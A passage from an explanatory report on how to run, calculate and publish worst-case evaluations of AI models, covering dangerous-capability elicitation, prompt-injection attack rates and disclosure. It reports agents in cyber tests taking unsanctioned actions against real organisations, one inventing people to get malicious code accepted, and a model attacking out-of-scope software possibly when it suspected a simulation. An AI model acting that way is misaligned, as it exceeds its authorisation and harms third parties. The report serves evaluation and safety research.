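| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others, and similar on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by little | Not compared |

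On one biology test, which asked for long answers about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score was a poor guide to the worst case. The trained version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The released model had never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. Training on hacking challenges did little to fix these weaknesses. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Other methods, including allowing more attempts and training on successful examples, added at most four points.

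OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Since the trained gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was also below High. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The reasoning is sound if o3's rating was right, but in biology the margin below High may have been thin. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry, and the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in the outside tests.

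Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed the true maximum. Their training data was limited, their harnesses were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But their comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss was trained further. This makes the finding of a small added risk more convincing, but it is not evidence about the absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both added and absolute risk because small increases accumulate. If ten releases in a row each add 3 points to the best available score, the total increase is 30 points.

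Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Later that month AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US closed models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the shorter gap held, open-weight models would match it at hacking between January and April 2027, and their users would be able to remove any safeguards.

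Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering was effective for open-weight protein models but might not withstand further training. An evaluator who tested the weights only as released could therefore overestimate how well the filter protects against an attacker who can retrain the model.

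### A simulated or a live environment

A live environment is more realistic, but it lets the model do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tested models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to see what they could do. In an evaluation on July 28, 2026, agents attempted one challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

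A simulation keeps the model from reaching real systems, but the model may notice that nothing in it is real. AISI accepted that limitation when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Astra worked on difficult hacking challenges while other AI models generated the responses to its commands. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block attacks.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the scope of the challenge.

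If a report doesn't say that the test was simulated, "Astra attacked outside software in 29.2% of runs" sounds as if real systems were attacked, when none were. Readers also miss the main uncertainty about the result. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had recognised the simulation, the rate on real systems could be far lower. However, models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

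The 29.2% completion rate describes Astra as a tester might run it, without the classifiers that protect a customer's copy. If a report doesn't mention the classifiers, readers will probably assume that a customer's copy would complete these attacks just as often. If the classifiers stopped 90% of the attacks, the rate would be about 3%, and if they stopped 99%, it would be about 0.3%. Readers can't tell from the 29.2% figure which of these is closer.

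The instructions also matter. The OpenAI system card includes earlier results from AISI, in which Astra showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI had chosen challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, so neither rate is an estimate for everyday work.

Under AISI's conditions, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. But Gooding reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A developer that had run only that test would have had no reason to expect AISI's result. Worst-case testing of what a model tends to do therefore has to cover several different situations, because making one situation more extreme may not reveal the behaviour.

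### The case for pessimism and the case for realism

The argument for worst-case testing is that a danger can't be ruled out without it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. To rule them out, OpenAI would have needed evidence that Astra lacked these capabilities even with strong elicitation. Failing tests run with safeguards on and a small budget would have been almost no evidence of that, because an attacker could remove either limit.

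Even a severe test may underestimate a model's capabilities. AISI stressed that its Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum capabilities and that their actual capabilities were probably greater, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out under the test conditions, but when an attack fails, a better attempt might still have worked. The developer therefore also needs a margin between the worst result and its threshold.

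The main objection to worst-case tests is that they measure a system nobody deploys and cause needless alarm. The Zero Energy results give this objection some support. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median.

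OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Similarly, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both called the exercises artificial stress tests that did not necessarily reflect real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

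Evaluators run models with reduced safeguards, and in July 2026 some of those models acted against real organisations. Users can get part of the same access through jailbreaks, and anyone can get that access with an open-weight model. The objection that "nobody deploys it" is therefore too strong, though it is right about how people can misread the results.

Whether the alarm is needless depends on what people do with the result. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said Zero Energy did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he still urged organisations to act, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice, such as disconnecting systems that don't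 need internet access, was sensible before the test and would still be sensible if the test had overstated the danger.

Reporting a typical result beside the worst case answers most of the objection and keeps the evidence needed to rule out a danger. Wallace and colleagues did this by testing gpt-oss before and after further training. AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position inside the network and another outside it.

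For the invented hacking test, the results might be:

| Safeguards | Harness and attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On, plain requests | Ordinary harness, one attempt | 41% |
| Off | Ordinary harness, one attempt | 46% |
| Off | Best available harness, ten attempts | 63% |

The 41% is the better estimate of what an ordinary customer would get, and the 63% means the developer can't rule out a score above its 50% threshold. Turning off the safeguards raised the score by 5 points, to 46%, and the better harness and extra attempts added the other 17. Without the 46% figure, a reader might attribute the whole 22-point difference to the safeguards.

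None of these results shows whether the safeguards would keep the criminal group below 50%. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat the test with the safeguards on, using the best harness and ten attempts, while skilled testers attack the safeguards.

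## How to calculate and report a worst-case result

After settling the range of conditions, an evaluator still has to combine many attempts into one score. In the invented hacking test, five runs under the original conditions averaged 40.8%. Suppose the model solved 104 of the 200 tasks in at least one of those runs, and 44 in all five. The score is then 22% if a task must be solved in every run, 41% if the runs are averaged, and 52% if one success is enough. Only the last is above the developer's 50% threshold. A threshold, like a score, therefore needs a stated number of attempts.

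### Success within several attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let *k* be the attempt budget, the number of tries the evaluator allows before counting a task as failed. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every attempt fails:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an attack gets past a safeguard 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the safeguard instead always fails on a fixed 2% of requests and never on the rest, an attacker who tries each request 100 times will still succeed on only 2% of requests.

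For reliability, the relevant figure is the chance that every attempt succeeds, which is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding at eight jobs in a row.

Both formulas apply to a single task and can give badly wrong answers when applied to an average over many tasks. For the hacking test, using the 40.8% average predicts that the model would solve 93% of tasks at least once in five runs and 1% of them in all five. The actual figures were 52% and 22%, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others.

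If tasks differ in difficulty, calculating from their average success rate overestimates the chance of success within *k* attempts and underestimates the chance of success on all *k*. For example, if one task has a 4% chance of success per attempt and another has 0%, the average is 2%, which gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chances are 98% for the first task and 0% for the second, which average 49%. The 87% is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who repeats the same attempt, but an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it.

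Counting is better than calculating from an average. Suppose an evaluator tries one task ten times, succeeds twice, and wants the chance of success within five attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 196 of them include at least one success, so the estimate is 78%. For *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results. The method can't give an estimate for more attempts than the evaluator made.

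### Why "within one attempt" must stand beside the number

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, helped build a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic published results for one attempt and for 15 attempts in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts, but for an older model and another Gray Swan benchmark. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the independence formula to the single-attempt figure.

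| Model | One attempt | Attempt budget | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time. For Opus 4.5 it is fairly close at ten attempts but far off at 100, presumably because the attacker has already tried the attacks most likely to work by then. But the single-attempt figure alone would be a much worse guide, because someone who read only that 4.7% of attacks succeed would not guess that a persistent attacker succeeds 63% of the time.

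Leaving out the number of attempts also ruins comparisons. A reader who saw 2.0% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol might conclude that Sol is about one and a half times as easy to attack. The 2.0% is for 15 attempts and the 3.1% is for one. At 15 attempts each, attacks on Sol succeed ten times as often. (Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some.)

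Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* clearly labels what its figures measure. In December 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse, which is the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt. It also listed 0.8% for reward hacking, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete a task. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't sensibly be compared.

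The word "attempt" needs a definition too. In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts each message from a user as an attempt, so an attack over 20 messages counts as 20 attempts. Of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% broke a model, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke a model at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, so if everyone had the same 2.8% chance per message, almost all would have succeeded. Skill and persistence evidently varied a great deal, so a threat model with an expert attacker needs the experts' success rate.

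The success rate also depends on the quality of the attacks. The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 is for attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes another public competition, in which only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The scenarios differed, so attack quality may not explain the whole gap, but a competition's success rate includes weak attempts in its denominator.

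In another set of tests, Anthropic addresses the problem by reporting two measures. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure suits a threat model in which many attackers each try once, and the second suits one determined attacker. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did when Anthropic added a filter to Claude Mythos 5. The share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a report with only one measure would have suggested that the filter clearly helped or clearly hurt.

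### The best of several runs

Evaluators often report the highest score from several runs as the worst case for a dangerous capability, but part of that score is due to chance. Suppose repeated runs of the same model on the same test produce normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten runs will then exceed the mean by about 4.6 points on average.

| Number of runs | Expected gap between highest and mean, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 3 points |
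|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

The gap between the maximum and average scores grows with the number of runs, so a maximum means little unless the number of runs is also reported. If a developer ran its old model twice and its new model ten times and published the best score for each, the new model would appear about 3 points better even if the two were identical.

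Choosing the best of several harnesses or prompts creates the same bias. Among ten equally good prompts, the top scorer will seem 4.6 points better than the average. Running the winning prompt again and reporting the new score removes most of the gain due to luck and keeps any real improvement.

The highest run is also the wrong figure for an attacker who can retry. In the hacking test, the best of the five runs solved 86 tasks (43%), which is more than the model solves on a typical run. But the model solved 104 different tasks (52%) across the five runs, so an attacker with five attempts at each target would succeed on 52% of them.

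The best practice is to report the mean, the highest score, the number of runs and the standard deviation together, as in "mean 40.8%, highest 43%, five runs, standard deviation 1.9 points". A reader can then check the highest score against the table. Here the expected gap between the highest score and the mean is 1.16 × 1.9, or 2.2 points, which matches the actual gap, so chance alone could explain the 43%. If the highest score were 10 points above the mean, it would need another explanation. The model might have found a shortcut in that run, or a technique that an attacker could learn to repeat.

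### What zero failures prove

The true rate of harmful behaviour can be above zero even if an evaluation finds none in 300 trials. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful behaviour in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. For 300 trials, the bound is almost exactly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful behaviour.

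The upper bound rises if the grader misses cases. If it catches 80% of harmful behaviour, 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 240 with a perfect grader, and the bound becomes 1.2%.

What counts as a trial can be debatable. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a web browser against attacks by professional red-teamers (people paid to find weaknesses), with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% if each of the 1,290 attempts counts as a trial, but 2.3% if each scenario does. The larger figure is safer because ten attempts in the same scenario may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt.

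Neither bound covers kinds of scenarios that were not tested. The calculation treats the 129 scenarios as a random sample of the situations that matter, but Anthropic curated them. An attack that nobody thought to include could succeed every time without affecting the result.

### From the test to deployment

For a product that handles a million requests a day, an upper bound of 1% still allows 10,000 daily failures. To lower the bound to one in a million by the same method, the evaluator would need about 3 million trials with no failures.

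Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from far fewer queries. They measured the probability that each query would produce bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability of 0.01% distinguishes it from one that never produces the behaviour. The evaluator can also see how quickly these small probabilities grow among the riskiest queries.

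They found that if *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in *n*, then −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives 2.25 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. Someone who sent that last query 100 times would have about an 87% chance of eliciting the failure at least once, even though the original 1,000 queries, sent once each, would probably have produced no failure.

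The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of to two points. It is based on the statistics of extremes, which people also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using four Anthropic models, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of mistake, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler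 method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* different queries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. The chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to succeed. For example, if a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

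The forecasts rest on several assumptions that a report would have to repeat:

- The test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. A test built from last year's traffic may miss new uses.
- Attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues generated their queries in advance, whereas a real attacker changes the next query after seeing the last answer.
- The test captures the start of the tail. With only ten points behind the line, one unusual query can move the forecast a long way.
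- The measured behaviour stands for the harmful one. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because repeated sampling would have cost much more.

The checks covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but a billion real queries is a million times more than a test of 1,000. For now, a forecast like this is a good reason to fix a problem before release, but it is weak evidence that no problem exists.

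### Ten runs out of 122

In its August 2026 report on the incident in its cyber tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, but this is not a share of runs, because one run can contain several actions. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 8.2% figure is about 4.5% to 14.4%, using the Wilson formula, which works well for small proportions.

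The 8.2% is an average over seven models, but AISI's breakdown lets a reader partly separate them. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, and all the others came from Claude Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
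| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled figure is far too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for the other models, and it depends on how many runs AISI gave each one. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have been affected at the same rate. The row for the five other models also combines their results. If each had about nine runs and none were affected, the upper bound for any one model would still be roughly 28%.

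It is also doubtful that the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so one affected run could make others more likely. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the pooled rate would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Those runs tested something different, and reporting a separate rate for them would show how much the mistake contributed.

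In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or 3.2%. The sample was large enough to make chance unimportant, but the pooled rate hid large differences between models. Individual models' rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. A worst-case report should give the worst model's rate, and someone choosing a model needs the rates for all 13.

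### These tasks or tasks like them

Even for a single model, an evaluator has to decide which tasks the score describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The margin of error for generalized accuracy therefore has to account for chance variation in which questions were chosen.

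If the hacking test result describes just these 200 tasks, only run-to-run variation counts. Five runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points then give a margin of about 2.4 points, for a range of 38% to 43%. If the result is meant to apply to similar tasks, the margin is about 6 points, and the range widens to 35% to 47%.

An evaluator who wants to narrow the wider interval needs more tasks, because more runs would hardly help. The variance of a single result is 0.408 × 0.592, or about 0.24. About 0.07 of this is run-to-run spread (200 × 0.019²), and the other 0.17 comes from differences between tasks. Running the test five times instead of once divides only the 0.07 by five, so the margin shrinks from about 7 points to 6.

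Evaluators often calculate the standard error for both kinds of accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, explains that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

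Keller and colleagues also tested a more complex method, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. It gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions about the data, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose those assumptions.

Such a model also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Extra attempts should therefore help more with the fallacies, where a wrong answer is more often due to chance, so worst-case results can differ greatly even when the averages are the same.

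### Reliability

For someone who relies on an agent, the pattern of failures matters as much as their number. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times (they used five) and report how much each task's outcome varies.

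They divide reliability into four parts:

| Part | Question | How to test it on the hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way under the same conditions? | Repeat each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword the instructions, or make a tool time out |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Ask for its confidence and compare it with the result |
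| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Check transcripts for forbidden actions and rate their severity |

Surprisingly, agents in their tests often coped well with a broken tool but failed when someone rephrased a request without changing its meaning. Bad answer keys especially distorted measures of predictability, because a rightly confident agent appeared overconfident when the grader marked its correct answer wrong.

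The main argument against reporting all this is cost. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and testing reworded prompts adds to that. The expense is hard to justify for a model that only drafts text for a person to check, but much easier to justify for an agent that works alone. A 90% success rate may not be good enough for such an agent, because at that rate it would complete eight jobs in a row less than half the time.

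A worst-case report needs to describe severity separately from any count of runs. AISI's count of 10 runs would be the same if every agent had merely opened a forbidden web page. In the most serious case, which AISI described separately, an agent invented several people to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

### A model result

The main result should fit in a sentence that still makes sense when someone copies it out of the report. For the hacking test, it could read:

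"The model solved 126 of 200 hacking tasks (63%) with safeguards off, our best harness, and up to ten attempts per task. With safeguards on, an ordinary harness, and one attempt per task, it solved an average of 40.8% over five runs."

The table beneath it should list every measure that a reader might confuse with another, and any important test that the evaluator did not run. It should also state the scoring rule, because changing only how cheating was scored moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to over 270.

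| Safeguards and harness | What the score counts | Result | 95% interval for similar tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, ordinary | Tasks solved on one attempt, mean | 40.8% (lowest run 38%, highest 43%) | 35% to 47% | 5 |
| On, ordinary | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 52% | 45% to 59% | Same 5 |
| On, ordinary | Tasks solved on all five attempts | 22% | 17% to 28% | Same 5 |
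| Off, ordinary | Tasks solved on one attempt | 46% | 39% to 53% | 1 |
| Off, best available | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 63% | 56% to 69% | 10 |
| On and under skilled attack, best available | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | Not tested | – | 0 |

*Scoring: a task counts as solved only if the model exploited the intended flaw. Solutions copied from elsewhere count as failures.*

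## What to publish and what to withhold

Someone has to decide who may see an evaluation's worst-case result, such as the 63% in the hacking test, and who may see its test conditions, tasks, harness and any attack that worked. There are good reasons to keep some of these private, but each applies only to certain items, and hardly any apply to ordinary test conditions.

### The case for publication

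Without the test conditions, readers misread scores, as many did when they compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. They also can't find the evaluator's mistakes. ISED, Canada's innovation department, wants transparency to be the default partly because details let other researchers find flaws in a test and improve it. A security expert couldn't find a flaw from the 41% alone, but after reading that every attempt at the hacking tasks ended after ten minutes, the expert might point out that some of the exploits take an hour to run.

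Publication also helps people outside the company prepare. The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) argues that governments and other outsiders need this evidence to avoid both too little caution and too much. Early warning of a capability gives them time to build defences, which is especially valuable before the release of an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

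A developer that controls what it reveals also has an incentive to publish whatever makes its model look safe, such as only the results with safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. This isn't evidence that AI developers do the same, but readers of a model report have little more chance of noticing missing data than Vioxx patients did.

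### What each objection covers

The most serious objection to publishing details is that they may help attackers. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Attackers can use a working jailbreak as is, and ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would amount to giving the public a step-by-step playbook. The objection also applies to sets of questions and answers about making weapons, but not to a token limit, because an attacker gains nothing useful from learning that the evaluator allowed two million tokens per attempt.

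A summary that looks harmless can reveal an attack method. An attacker who reads "The safeguards failed on 40% of requests written as verse" learns to try verse. ISED therefore wants evaluators to work out what someone could infer from a description before they publish it. "One kind of rewording succeeded 40% of the time" would be safer and would still include the success rate.

Disclosing that safeguards were off is rarely hazardous. Listing the safeguards that were on can be, if one of them works partly because users don't know about it. Anthropic once defended a hidden safeguard on the use of Claude for AI development by arguing that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around, and so can be targeted more narrowly, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic later made the safeguard visible. Its argument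 has some merit, but hidden safeguards also distort evaluations, because an outside evaluator who doesn't know about them will attribute a low score to the model. A developer that keeps a safeguard secret should at least tell its evaluators about it.

Another objection is that published tasks may enter the training data of later models and make their scores too high (contamination). Evaluators can add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a model trained on the test. But ISED notes that keeping anything public out of training data is difficult. A developer could also use the published tasks to generate similar ones for training, and the new tasks wouldn't contain the string. Contamination is a good reason to withhold tasks and solutions, but not the score, the budget or the number of runs.

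Models trained on published material might also learn to recognise a test. The risk comes mainly from exact prompts, the names of test machines, and full transcripts, most of which an evaluator would withhold anyway to prevent contamination.

Commercial value is harder to deal with, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In the hacking test, the better harness and extra attempts together added 17 points, so readers need to know what the harness does, such as keeping the model's reasoning between requests, and how much it changed the score. Most readers don't need its code, which rivals would like to have. The conflict is worse when the evaluation concerns a developer's internal progress, because the training details may be the main evidence.

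Finally, an alarming figure may do harm by itself. It could attract criminals to the model, which McCaslin and colleagues would class as an attention hazard, and a plaintiff could quote it in court. The strongest version of this objection is that a developer expecting bad publicity may never run the severe test.

This objection applies only to the worst-case score, not to the test conditions. Publishing the conditions makes the score less alarming, since "63% with safeguards off and ten attempts" sounds much better than "63%". Secrecy is also weak legal protection, because a judge may order the company to hand over its records. As for advertising the model to criminals, they can test a released model themselves, so hiding the score mostly disadvantages defenders who don't have time to do the same. An unreleased model is different, because thieves can infer from a high score that the weights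 are worth stealing. In that case, it makes sense to warn defenders privately and publish the score at release.

| Item | Main objection | What the public can still have |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit, attempts, number of runs | None | Exact figures |
| Safeguards on or off | Only if a safeguard depends on secrecy | A list of the others, and a statement that one is missing |
| Harness | Commercial value, and sometimes help to attackers | What it does and how it changed the score |
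| Tasks and solutions | Contamination, and hazardous content | How the evaluator made and checked them, with invented examples |
| Attacks that worked | Help to attackers | Success rate and attempt budget |
| Worst-case score | Publicity and lawsuits | The score with its conditions |

### Three audiences and an attestation

ISED suggests different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes and independent oversight organisations, can get sensitive details under appropriate controls. The developer gets detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so it can fix them.

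For the public version, the evaluator replaces each hazardous item with something safer. ISED suggests explaining how the evaluator created and validated the dataset, and adding metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. For the hacking test, the metadata could be the number of tasks of each type and difficulty. A synthetic example could be a task with the same structure as the real ones, built around a flaw that everyone patched years ago. The evaluator should say how often the model solved it, because readers may otherwise assume an easy example is typical.

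Readers still have to trust that these substitutes are accurate. To support that trust, an independent party can sign an attestation stating that it has seen the withheld details and describing what it found. STREAM accepts an attestation in place of any detail that the developer reasonably believes would be against the public interest to reveal. This exception is broad, but it doesn't obviously cover details that would only help a competitor.

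An attestation is more useful if it also covers the decision to withhold, because people who read only the public version can't check that decision themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its review of another Anthropic risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

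Sharing secrets with another organisation gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator should therefore send a trusted body only what it needs for the attestation. It might be better to show the body a working attack prompt on the evaluator's own premises.

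### Keeping some tasks secret

ISED proposes that evaluators hold back part of each test set to limit contamination. A later model that trained on the published part should score noticeably higher on that part than on the secret part.

Suppose the evaluator randomly picks 100 of the 200 hacking tasks to share and keeps the other 100 secret. At scores near 41%, the gap between the two halves has a margin of error of about 14 points, so comparing the halves would reveal only heavy contamination. The secret half alone also gives an uncontaminated score, with a margin of about 10 points, or about 14 if the evaluator kept only 50 tasks secret. ISED calls the right amount to withhold an open question, but takes the view that only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce the risk.

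Secret tasks can also leak during the test. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's service, every task passes through the developer's servers. The evaluator needs either an agreement that the developer won't train on the tasks or a supply of new tasks.

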